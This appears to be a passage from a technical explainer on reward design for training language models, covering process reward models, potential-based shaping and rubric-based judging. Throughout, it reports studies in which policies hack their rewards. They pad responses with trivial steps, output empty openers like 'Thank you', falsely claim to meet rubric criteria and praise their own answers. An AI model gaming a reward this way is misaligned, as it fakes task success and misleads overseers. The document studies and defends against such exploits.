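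DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. Besides the risk of exploits, *DeepSeek-R1* cites the resources needed to retrain a PRM and the difficulty of defining a step in general reasoning. It also reports that deciding whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

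### Combining the scores of four steps

Suppose a PRM judges each step separately and gives 0.9 to a correct step and 0.1 to the bad division. The table compares four ways to turn these step scores into a reward for the whole response. The trivial steps are true statements, such as "1,200 is greater than 30", and each scores 0.9.

| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
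| Correct solution (40) | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic slip (45) | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slip, then ten trivial steps | 11.8 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First three steps, no answer | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the sum, the padded wrong answer scores more than three times as high as the correct one. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score doesn't solve this. If the amount is below 0.9, padding still raises the total, and if it is above 0.9, the model can raise the total by writing fewer steps.

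Padding also raises the mean whenever the added steps score above the existing average. For a response with $k$ steps and a mean of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with a mean of $\bar u$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r)$$

In the tank example, this is 10/14 × 0.2, or 0.14. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum. The last-step score is safe only if the PRM takes the earlier steps into account. A PRM that estimates the chance of success should still give a low score to "1,200 is greater than 30" when it follows an answer of 45.

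In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) derived this formula and tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one and searched for edits that raised the score. They found 44 such edits when they averaged the step scores and one when they took the minimum. Even padding with steps that had no content worked. On harder problems, they found 19 edits that raised the minimum, but the largest gain was 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the mean.

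Taking the minimum step score also has two weaknesses. The response with three sound steps and a slip gets 0.1, the same score a worthless answer might get, so the sound steps earn no credit. The unfinished response gets the same score as the correct solution because it stops before the difficult step and so contains no bad step.

### Training on the sum or the minimum

In reinforcement learning, the credit for a step usually includes the rewards for all the steps after it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this summing is the main reason policies exploit process reward models, because the total grows with the number of steps. Their method, PURE, finds the lowest-scoring step, credits that step and every earlier one with its score, and gives later steps no credit.

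To do this without changing the rest of the training code, they reweight the step scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the four scores for the slip become about 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999, and their sum is almost exactly the lowest score.

In one experiment, researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K and used its step scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write planning steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution itself.

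The minimum worked much better. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run. In the last column, a tenth of the problems also had a final-answer reward.

| Model | Before training | PRM, minimum | Final answer only | PRM plus some final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
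| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The runs with a process reward model (PRM) needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the accuracy of the final-answer run. The advantage of combining the rewards is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three trained versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%.

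Taking the minimum delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. In every run that used the process reward model (PRM) alone, the policy eventually learned to raise its reward while its accuracy fell. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at training step 270. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores a step without information about whether anything will follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores.

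A different exploit appeared when Cheng and colleagues compared each step with the average score per step in the other responses. This penalised responses with more steps, so the model learned to write everything as a single step. DeepSeek's difficulty in defining a step is therefore a practical problem for the reward too, because the policy decides where its steps begin and end. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported that PRM rewards could lead to nonsensical text and unnecessary steps.

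### Credit for progress

A true step can be useless, so a designer may prefer to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. In the tank response, the first step raises the chance from 50% to 70%, so it gets a reward of 0.2. The step "1,200 is greater than 30" is true but doesn't change the chance, so it gets no reward.

The table compares this with the credit that each step receives under the sum and the minimum, before the algorithm subtracts any average.

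| Step | Sum of this and later scores | Minimum | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flows with the drain open | 2.8 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| 2. Gain of 30 litres a minute | 1.9 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3. 1,200 divided by 30 | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4. 45 minutes | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Only the last column clearly separates the sound steps from the mistake. Its entries add up to −0.5, because the chance of success starts at 50% and ends at zero. If the last step had been "40 minutes", it would have earned 0.1 and the total would have been +0.5. Progress credit therefore rewards the good steps in a wrong response while keeping its total one point below that of a correct response.

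*TACO* (2026) applies the idea to tool use. It checks the model's answer before and after a tool call and rewards the change in correctness, so a call that doesn't change the answer gets no reward.

### Why padding earns nothing in total

Progress credit is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A potential $\Phi$ is any function that gives a number to each state, where a state here is the question plus the steps written so far. The designer keeps the ordinary outcome reward and adds the change in potential at every step:

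$$F_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Over a response with $n$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} F_t = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every finished response to zero, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the question, so every response to that question gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

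In the tank example, the potentials are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and finally 0, so the added rewards are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, which total −0.5. The correct answer then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the slip earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, as before.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the sentence "Let me check this carefully" wrongly raises the estimated potential from 0.9 to 0.97. The sentence earns 0.07, but when the potential drops to zero at the end, the response loses 0.97 instead of 0.9, so it gains nothing overall. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, as long as it is zero in every final state.

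Some training algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the added reward must then be $\gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$ with the same $\gamma$. If a designer uses 0.98 in the shaping term but doesn't discount the reward, each trivial step that leaves the potential at 0.9 lowers the total reward by 0.018. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately uses a discount that depends on length to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress.

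Shaping can help only if the algorithm gives different steps different credit. Standard GRPO adds up the reward for the whole response and subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant −0.5 and leaves the same advantages as the binary reward. If the algorithm credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, the four steps of the response containing the slip receive −0.5, −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9. The bad division, in the fourth step, gets the largest penalty. Over many samples the third step averages +0.1, because 90% of the responses that continue from it succeed.

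An algorithm can also credit each step only with its own change in potential. Sound steps in a failed response then get positive credit immediately, but errors in the potential no longer cancel. For example, "Let me check this carefully" keeps its credit of 0.07, and the final step is penalized instead. For a related reason, *TACO*, which applies its progress reward within GRPO, presents the theorem as support for the method, not as a guarantee.

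### What an unfinished answer can keep

Potential-based shaping serves only one of the two purposes of partial credit. It can help a model learn to reach 40, but it can't give credit to an unfinished solution for being useful to a reader. A response that stops after "the time is 1,200 divided by 30" has a final potential of zero and no answer, so it earns −0.5 in total, the same as the response that gives 45 as its answer.

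A designer who thinks the unfinished response deserves more can base the reward on its final state. If the reward is the estimated chance of success, stopping after the third step earns 0.9. Finishing also earns 0.9 on average, since the model gets the division right 90% of the time. The model therefore has no reason to finish even when the estimate is exact, and if the estimate is 0.95, stopping earns more.

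*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up the guarantee so that partial progress counts. Its potential equals 1 only when the verifier accepts the result, so every successful run still scores higher than every failed one. But training may still favor an approach that never succeeds. For example, an approach that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise scores 0.1 averages 0.46, which is less than one that never succeeds but always scores 0.6. Lasting credit can also let a common, mediocre response stall training, as Shang and colleagues proved.

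The guarantee that step rewards leave the best policy unchanged is easy to lose by accident. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds up the changes in a learned score for reasoning quality, so the total is the finished response's score. That score differs between responses, so the usual theorem doesn't apply, although the paper claims that the best policy stays the same. Bonuses for reaching milestones also lack the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that a bonus given once can still change which course of action is best, and that one given at every step can favour longer attempts.

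### Two policies trained only on PRM scores

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) is the most direct test of what happens when a PRM is the only reward. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, once with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

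With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy answered every problem with the single line "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The line contains no error, so its lowest step score is the maximum.

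The researchers reworded the Skywork policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, keeping the mathematics the same, to find out what the policy had learned. If the higher scores had come from better reasoning, rewording should have made little difference to them.

| Solutions to 2025 AIME problems | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

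Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Rewording alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because in a separate test with the larger 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average. The researchers attribute the remaining 57% of the gain to content, but it can hardly reflect correct reasoning, since the policy solved almost none of the problems it trained on.

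The experiment shows that a rising PRM score can be entirely misleading, but it leaves open whether PRMs are worse than outcome verifiers for such a small policy. The problems were very hard for it (an accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one of the 30 problems), so a final-answer reward might have taught it little as well.

The policy trained on the Qwen PRM collapsed completely, even though that PRM looked safer than the Skywork PRMs in two tests that involved no training. In the first test, the researchers inserted false assumptions into solutions, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.78, although many of the corrupted solutions kept high scores. In the second test, the researchers searched for 100-token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best sequence raised the smaller Skywork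 PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the Qwen PRM's average fell from 0.287 to 0.245. A designer who plans to train on a PRM should therefore also test it with a short training run and compare the reward with true accuracy throughout.

### Stronger PRMs and safer uses

One response to these failures is to train the PRM against an opponent. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a second model to rewrite correct steps as wrong ones. This model receives a reward of 1 if the PRM accepts the wrong step, 0 if the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM trains on these errors, which become subtler as the opponent improves.

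Other models solving mathematics problems were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate when guided by the resulting PRM than by the best existing one. For three of the four models in the main comparison, the gain was between 1.3 and 2.7 points. The PRM helped choose steps while the solver's weights stayed fixed, so these experiments don't show whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

Shihab and Afrin tried a more limited repair by training the Qwen PRM on the padded solutions it had scored too highly. A fresh search found a successful edit for 14.8% of the problems before the repair and for 3.7% to 7.4% afterwards. The largest gain in score fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well as training on the diverse set their search had collected.

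Another option is to use step scores only to rank answers, as Lightman and colleagues did. When Cheng and colleagues' PRM chose from 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. When Gadetsky and colleagues used ten PRMs to choose from eight answers, the PRMs averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% on three benchmarks, while perfect selection would have scored 69.1%. The Qwen PRM that had rewarded an empty opening line scored 60.6%. Ranking is safer than training on the scores because the model that writes the answers hasn't learned which answers the PRM scores highly.

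During training, a designer can similarly use the PRM only to filter or rank responses that the outcome verifier has accepted. This denies reward to the empty opening line, which has no answer, but also to the three sound steps that led to 45.

### Process and outcome rewards compared

In recent comparisons, process rewards have led to higher accuracy, at least with small models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems. Their process reward needed no PRM. A program compared each calculation with those in a reference solution and rewarded the share that matched, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. If the reference for the tank has the calculations 40 − 10 = 30 and 1,200 / 30 = 40, the response with the slip matches one of the two and receives 0.5.

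| Weight on process reward | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The paper's figures for 45 questions contradict its abstract, which says that process rewards also led to more valid reasoning. Only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's. The process-trained model's solutions also differed more from the reference length, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. The model got more answers right, but its solutions were longer and less coherent, so its higher accuracy is not evidence of better reasoning.

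Gadetsky and colleagues compared a final-answer reward with two process reward models (PRMs), using the minimum of the step rewards as in PURE. They trained the supervised PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and the unsupervised PRM on the same solutions without the labels. To train the unsupervised PRM, they tentatively marked each step as right or wrong, and a general language model scored the plausibility of the marks across several solutions together. The PRM learned to predict the error positions that scored highest.

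The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. An asterisk marks runs evaluated at the last checkpoint before the policy began to exploit the reward.

| Policy | Final answer | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 48.6* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |

The unsupervised PRM did slightly better than the final-answer reward for the larger models and four points better for the smallest. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training on it without any sign of an exploit, so Cheng and colleagues were too pessimistic when they called exploits inevitable for a policy trained only on a PRM. The researchers could not fully explain why the unsupervised PRM was more robust. Accuracy doesn't explain it, since the best supervised PRMs are better at locating errors.

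These results also weaken the case for Cheng and colleagues' remedy. Adding final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems had kept their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B stable, but the same policy collapsed anyway with Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised PRM. The asterisked figures also call for some caution, because a designer must know the true accuracy to stop training at the right moment. Even a project that trains only on step scores therefore needs some problems with known answers.

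### Formal checkers

For some subjects, a program can check reasoning without a learned model. In the programming language Lean, a small, trusted program verifies every inference in a proof, so it would reject 1,200 / 30 = 45 however fluently the model being graded presented it.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train models on logic questions whose answer was true, false or unknown. Each response had three parts, arguing in turn that the statement was true, that it was false and that the premises didn't settle it. The first two parts included formal proofs. Lean checked each proof as a whole, and credit for it applied only to the words in that part, so a valid proof could earn credit even if the response's final answer was wrong.

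The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed on six sets of logic questions when the researchers changed where this credit went. All versions also had a reward for the final answer and format.

| Credit for each part | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.7% |
| Applied to the matching part | 93.7% |
| Applied to the whole response | 90.8% |
| Applied to a random stretch of text | 86.9% |
| Swapped between the arguments for and against | 72.8% |

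Placing the credit correctly raised accuracy by one point, while misplacing it lowered accuracy by up to 20. Most of the improvement came from other sources. Translating the questions into Lean raised accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% before any training, and a control run with random rewards reached 91.9%.

A formal checker doesn't solve the padding problem. Lean accepts "1,200 = 1,200" as readily as a useful step, so a sum over verified steps would still reward trivial ones. Lean also checks only the formal version of a question, so if a Lean translation of the tank problem assumes that the drain is open, Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 40 minutes.

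## Giving credit by rubric

A language model, unlike Lean, can read a solution to the tank problem in ordinary English and check whether it states the assumption that the drain is open. Designers usually turn this check into a reward with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the judge, answers yes or no to each criterion, and a program combines the answers.

### From yes-or-no judgements to a reward

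Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something a response should do and negative for a fault. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds, and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The table applies a short rubric to three responses to the tank problem. Assume that the first two show their working.

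| Criterion | Weight | 45 (arithmetic slip) | 40 if open, 30 if shut | 40 (lucky guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out that the tank gains 30 litres a minute with the drain open | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Divides 1,200 by the inflow correctly | 3 | no | yes | no |
| Says that an open drain is an assumption, or answers for both cases | 3 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

An answer key gives these responses 0, 0 and 1. The rubric ranks the careful conditional answer first and the guess last, but small changes in wording can undo this ranking. If the second criterion were "contains no arithmetic errors", the guess would earn 0.3 because it contains no arithmetic, and so would "I don't know".

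### Checklists compared with one overall judgement

A judge could instead give a single verdict on the whole response. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the AI company Cohere. They trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on about 56,000 requests with explicit requirements such as word limits and forbidden words. DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a checklist of equally weighted items, and the reward was the share of items the judge accepted.

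In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with authors, reasons, and "Happy reading!" at the end. A response that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8. A remark about preferring science fiction earns 0.

The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check. Before training, the model scored 73.9%.

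| Judge during training | Checklist | One overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

Training with the rule-based program itself reached 88.9%. The checklist helped the smaller judge but not the larger one, which fits Dash and colleagues' explanation. Averaging several judgements reduces random error, but it also gives credit to responses that fail part of the request.

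Their measurements of GPT-OSS-20B show how large the two effects are. When judging whole responses, the model accepted only 47.7% of those that met every rule and rejected 66.2% of the others. When judging one item at a time, it accepted 87.3% of the items that a response met and rejected 71.7% of the items that a response failed. The next table applies these rates to a request with five items, assuming that errors on different items are independent. It gives the average squared difference between the reward and a strict target, which is 1 if the response meets every item and 0 otherwise.

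| Items the response meets | Error with checklist | Error with one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Two of five | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Four of five | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from recognising full successes, and the checklist is worse for near misses. The 47.7% may also make overall judgements look weaker than they are, because a judge reading the whole response might reject *1984* as an example of science fiction, while the rule-based program would not check whether the example fits.

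The quality of both the checklist and the judge mattered. After 200 training steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the model scored 75.1% with checklists it had written itself before training, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9% with the dataset's own list of requirements. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists and a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, it did not improve, scoring 73.8%.

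### When the policy marks its own work

Using one model as both policy and judge avoids running a second model, but each update can then raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of improving the responses. In the simplest version of this setup, Dash and colleagues saw the IFEval score fall from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

As safeguards, they also trained the model as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, labelled only where repeated votes largely agreed. They collected several votes on each checklist item and applied a penalty that lowered the rate of "yes" votes on responses that had failed at least one item. The best run, with eight votes per item, reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The gain was modest and still depended on labelled examples from outside.

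The self-marking reward also reduces partial credit. A response that passes every item earns 1, and any other response earns the fraction of items it passes, multiplied by a factor $\beta$. If no response in a group passes every item, $\beta$ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### How a policy exploits a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a policy learns the mistakes of a fixed judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used only for evaluation, marked the same responses against the same rubrics. On responses from the starting policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83%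 of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

They evaluated the policy every 25 steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge credited for the first time since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

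If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of that, the rate is 40%.

| Subject and judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine under the weak judge, so the rise wasn't limited to small models.

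The rate is a share, so it would also rise if false credits stayed constant while real improvements became rarer. An outside test suggests the policy did get worse after step 200. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

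GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types of failure:

- The judge accepted part of a compound criterion (36.0%). On the tank problem, it might credit "finds the inflow and divides correctly" to the response that answers 45.
- The judge treated something implied as if the response had stated it (34.6%). It might read "with the drain open" as an admission that the open drain is an assumption.
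- The judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim (29.4%). A remark that drains affect filling times might earn credit for answering both cases.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types of false credit occurred in almost the same proportions for both judges.

### Better judging of an incomplete rubric

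Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model's responses on 78.4%.

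The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Less than 9% went to correctness or to leaving something out. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the number of claims.

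The ratings also depend on the panel's instructions, which were to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. On HealthBench, where about 76% of the rubric weight is on things to include, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between this imbalance and the decline as a correlation, since they did not train with a more balanced rubric.

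### A stopping signal without a stronger judge

Marking every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy answers questions with the rubric in its prompt. A program then measures how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

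$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right]$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the difference is −0.3. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it gives with the rubric. The designer stops training when $\Delta$ stops rising.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so they didn't show that the panel's scores had peaked.

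The method works only if the policy answers well when it sees the rubric. The starting medical model did, scoring 0.75 from the panel with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. But the signal can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers when it marked without the rubric.

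### Claiming to have met the criteria

A policy can also exploit a judge by stating that its response is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained on science rubrics. The model first imitated answers by a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and was told to maximise its score. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

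After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. One response to a request for a physics derivation received full marks although it contained no derivation. It included claims that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. Another response to the same question supplied formulas but received 0.648. The equivalent on the tank problem would be a response that includes the sentence "All assumptions are clearly stated" but states no assumptions.

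Wang and colleagues had the same judge mark the flagged responses again. This time they told it not to give credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. A program removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Marking of the same 4,096 responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
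| New instructions | 0.422 |
| New instructions and checked quotations | 0.404 |

Most of the drop came from the new instructions, not from the program that checked the quotations. This marking measured the exploit after training, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn if its reward depended on quotations. Such a policy might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote.

The preparation before reinforcement learning made a large difference. In the paper's own method, the model wrote its own responses and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token, instead of copying whole answers. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of the model's responses, and re-marking lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

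Even without the instruction to maximise the score, a model first trained by imitation learned to write outlines such as "Discuss the performance implications" and leave out the discussion, so the instruction doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Re-marking lowered that model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

A controlled experiment confirms that training can make a model worse when the judge rewards self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with and without a 0.5 bonus for praising its own answer. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus and fell to 36.1 with it.

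### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria before calculating the reward, and draws a new selection at each step so that the policy can't rely on the same criteria every time. It scores all the responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria. Otherwise, a response could beat a better one just because its criteria were easier to meet.

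On average, dropout only scales down the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change which responses score higher. But it also adds noise, which is largest for responses whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The scores below come from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which marked Qwen3-8B's responses to questions from other datasets.

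| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, stopping at the best checkpoint without dropout would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. Finding that checkpoint requires a stronger judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap.

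Dropout rates between 30% and 50% generally worked best, though at some model sizes either 30% or 50% gave little or no benefit. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. POW3R, which keeps every criterion but gives more weight to those that best separate the responses in a group, also gave slightly worse results there than dropping none.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. It further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects at every model size.

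### Attacking the rubric before training

Another repair looks for loopholes in the rubric before the policy can find them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RubricArmor, in which one language model writes a bad response that still satisfies every criterion. A judge confirms that the response earns full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is serious. A fourth role revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria remain intact. The cycle runs up to seven times.

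In one of their examples, a response correctly says that Paris is the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the revision adds a check for the false statement. The tank rubric has a similar loophole. The answer "40 minutes if the drain is open and 30 if it is shut, so 70 minutes in total" can satisfy all three criteria if it shows its working. A new criterion could require that the response give no other conclusion about the time.

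To test the rubrics, Yang and colleagues counted how often they gave the better of two responses the higher score.

| How the rubric was made | Better response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |
| RubricArmor, defects described but no bad response written | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, responses written without deliberate defects | 72.8% |

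The last two rows suggest that the method needs an actual bad response and can't rely on a model's general criticism of its own rubric. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so longer rubrics don't explain the gain.

They then trained three policies with the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. Some margins were small, and the results are only indirect evidence that the policies exploited their rewards less. The method also depends on a language model to recognise defects, so it can miss loopholes that the model doesn't detect.

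### Splitting criteria and penalising faults

RubricArmor also requires each criterion to check a single thing, which addresses the most common failure Mahmoud and colleagues found. If the tank rubric combined the inflow and the division into one criterion worth 7, a lenient judge would give the answer of 45 a score of 0.7 and a strict judge would give it 0. With separate criteria, both judges should give it 0.4. The experiments with RubricArmor vary the attack but not this rule, so they don't show how much splitting the criteria contributes.

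Negative criteria can address the bias towards adding material, but their weights must be chosen carefully. Suppose the tank rubric also penalizes giving a time that is wrong whether the drain is open or shut. The table shows the effect of two possible weights for this criterion.

| Weight of the fault | 45 (arithmetic slip) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| −5 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

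With a weight of −5, the penalty exceeds the 4 marks for finding the inflow, so the model does better by saying nothing. Such a penalty may suit a question about a drug dose, but it removes the incentive to attempt the tank problem when the model is likely to make a mistake.

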